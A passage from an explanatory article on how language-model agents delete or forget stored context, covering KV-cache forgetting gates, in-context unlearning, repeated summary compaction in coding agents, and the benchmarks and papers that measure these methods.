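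The complete system also did better on two other benchmarks without further training. On LongMemEval, the judge's score rose from 44.2 to 55.4 for Llama and from 53.2 to 57.8 for Qwen with GRPO. On questions about facts that had changed, the closest match to Mia's move to Rome, it rose by only 1.3 points for Llama and by 6.4 for Qwen. These gains can't be credited to the manager alone, because the researchers had also trained the answering model. On LoCoMo, training the answering model raised Llama's score from 47.8 to 62.7, so much of the improvement may come from reading the memory better rather than from editing it.

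### Removing entries from the cache

All three systems delete text. *Learning to Forget* (March 2026) describes SleepGate, which works on the keys and values that a transformer stores for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. One component flags an entry as outdated when a later entry seems to concern the same thing. A small network, the forgetting gate, then gives each entry a retention score $r$ between 0 and 1. The full design keeps high-scoring entries, merges middling ones into summaries, and deletes low-scoring ones.

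The experiments did not actually remove anything. They used a softer version that adds

$$b = 5\ln r$$

to an entry's attention score. If $r = 0.01$, then $b$ is about −23, which multiplies the entry's weight before normalisation by about $10^{-10}$. This is close to deletion in effect, but the entry stays in the cache and a higher score would bring it back.

The gate was trained to delete much more directly than the models that rewrite text. As well as rewarding correct recall, the training labelled outdated entries and penalised the gate for retaining too much. This requires knowing which entries are outdated, which is easy in artificial data.

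The model had 793,000 parameters, about 9,000 times fewer than a 7-billion-parameter model, and learned from scratch on artificial tokens. Each test stream updated a single key, so the gate could succeed by keeping only the newest value, without distinguishing a changed address from an unrelated fact that was still true. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether a large language model could learn to do this with ordinary text.

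Even in this setting, accuracy fell from 97% with 10 values to 73.5% with 15 and 16.5% with 30, although training had included up to 30 values. With 30 values, most wrong answers were old values. The paper attributes this partly to small amounts of attention still going to the 29 old entries. But 29 times $10^{-10}$ is still negligible, so the gate must have given some old values scores far higher than 0.01. The paper also proves that accuracy need not fall as updates accumulate, but the proof assumes that the gate reliably recognises outdated entries.

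### Forgetting on request

A model can also learn to act as if it had deleted something. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) introduces in-context knowledge unlearning, which fine-tunes a model to withhold a fact when the prompt names it as something to forget, while still answering other questions normally. An earlier approach put examples with flipped labels into the prompt, which taught the model to give wrong answers rather than withhold the fact.

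The paper's subtitle describes the models as ones that "pretend to forget", because they still compute the fact internally, as some unlearned models do. This may be enough for an assistant that should reveal a fact to some users but not others, since the fact has to remain available. It doesn't protect against someone who can read the activations, and it doesn't free any space in the context.

### Deleting before the question is known

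MemAgent and MEM1 receive the question before they choose what to delete. Many agents have to choose without it, because a user can ask about anything later. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026), a survey of methods for compressing context and memory, identifies discarding information before the question is known as the field's main weakness. Methods of very different kinds do this, and most of them can't recover what they discard.

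*KVMem* (2026) describes the basic problem with summaries that lose information. Two different histories can produce the same summary, and if a later question has a different answer for each history, a model that has only the summary can't be right in both cases. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) models this as a game in which one player chooses what to keep within a budget, and an adversary then picks the question.

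Suppose that an agent reads a list of 64 meetings, each in one of 16 equally likely rooms. Recording one room takes 4 bits. An agent that knows which meeting the user will ask about needs only those 4 bits, but one that doesn't know needs all 256 to be sure of answering. (Colaco and Lahjouji put the price of not knowing the question at the question's entropy. That would be just 6 bits here, which is far too low.)

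Outdated information is easier to delete safely. If a meeting moves to another room, the old room becomes irrelevant to nearly every later question, so an agent can delete it without knowing what the user will ask. The exceptions are questions about the past, such as where the meeting was originally going to be. It is harder to tell whether a new statement replaces an old one, which the untrained manager got wrong with Buddy and Scout.

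One reply to the objection is to keep a full copy elsewhere. Colaco and Lahjouji tested this with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on a document containing 12 facts. The model recalled between 33% and 56% of the facts at the end when it repeatedly replaced its memory with a summary, and about 95% when it kept the original passages in an archive and looked up the relevant one.

They call this an equal-budget comparison, but the archive stored every passage, so only the amount of text in the context was comparable. A 1.5-billion-parameter model is also likely to write poor summaries. They had predicted that errors would grow faster than the number of summaries, but the results don't clearly show this. The model lost roughly half of the facts however often it summarised.

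An archive also brings back part of the original problem. If it contains all of Mia's addresses, a search for her address will probably return several, and the model has to pick the current one. Zep, a memory system that the survey covers, handles this by recording when each fact was true and marking replaced facts as retired. This helps when a user's address has changed, but the old address stays in storage even if the user wants it erased.

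### Repeated compaction in working agents

Many agents already delete their own context routinely. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) describes the usual procedure, called compaction, in tools such as Claude Code and Codex. When the context is nearly full, the program has a model summarise the work so far, discards the rest and continues from the summary.

A long task may need compaction many times. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that each summary is then the agent's only record of the earlier work and the source for the next summary. If each compaction independently had a 90% chance of preserving a given detail, the detail would have only a 35% chance of surviving ten compactions.

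*CompAct-Bench* (November 2026) had models compress their context to 10% of its length during search, coding and office tasks. Accuracy afterwards ranged from 46.0% to 68.5% across models, averaging 56.7%. Models that compressed well in one kind of task tended to do so in others, though their rankings varied. This is some evidence that choosing what to keep is a general skill.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, from October, found much less of a problem in long, realistic tasks. For two models with million-token windows, it made no meaningful difference whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens, at 380,000 or in between. Saving the full context to a file where the agent could look up anything it had lost did not consistently beat a plain summary.

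The two results are compatible if benchmark tasks rarely depend on old details, as the October paper's title suggests. Coding agents may also have less to lose, because they can reread the program they are working on from disk, though they can't recover a user's passing remark about a deadline that way. Keeping only 10% of the context is a severe test, and a longer summary would leave more room for details that seem unimportant at the time.

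Compaction instructions in current tools mostly cover what to keep. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the Codex prompt, which calls for a concise summary of progress, decisions, constraints, user preferences, remaining steps and any critical data. The prompt has no instruction to identify earlier decisions or values that no longer apply, so the model has to work those out for itself.
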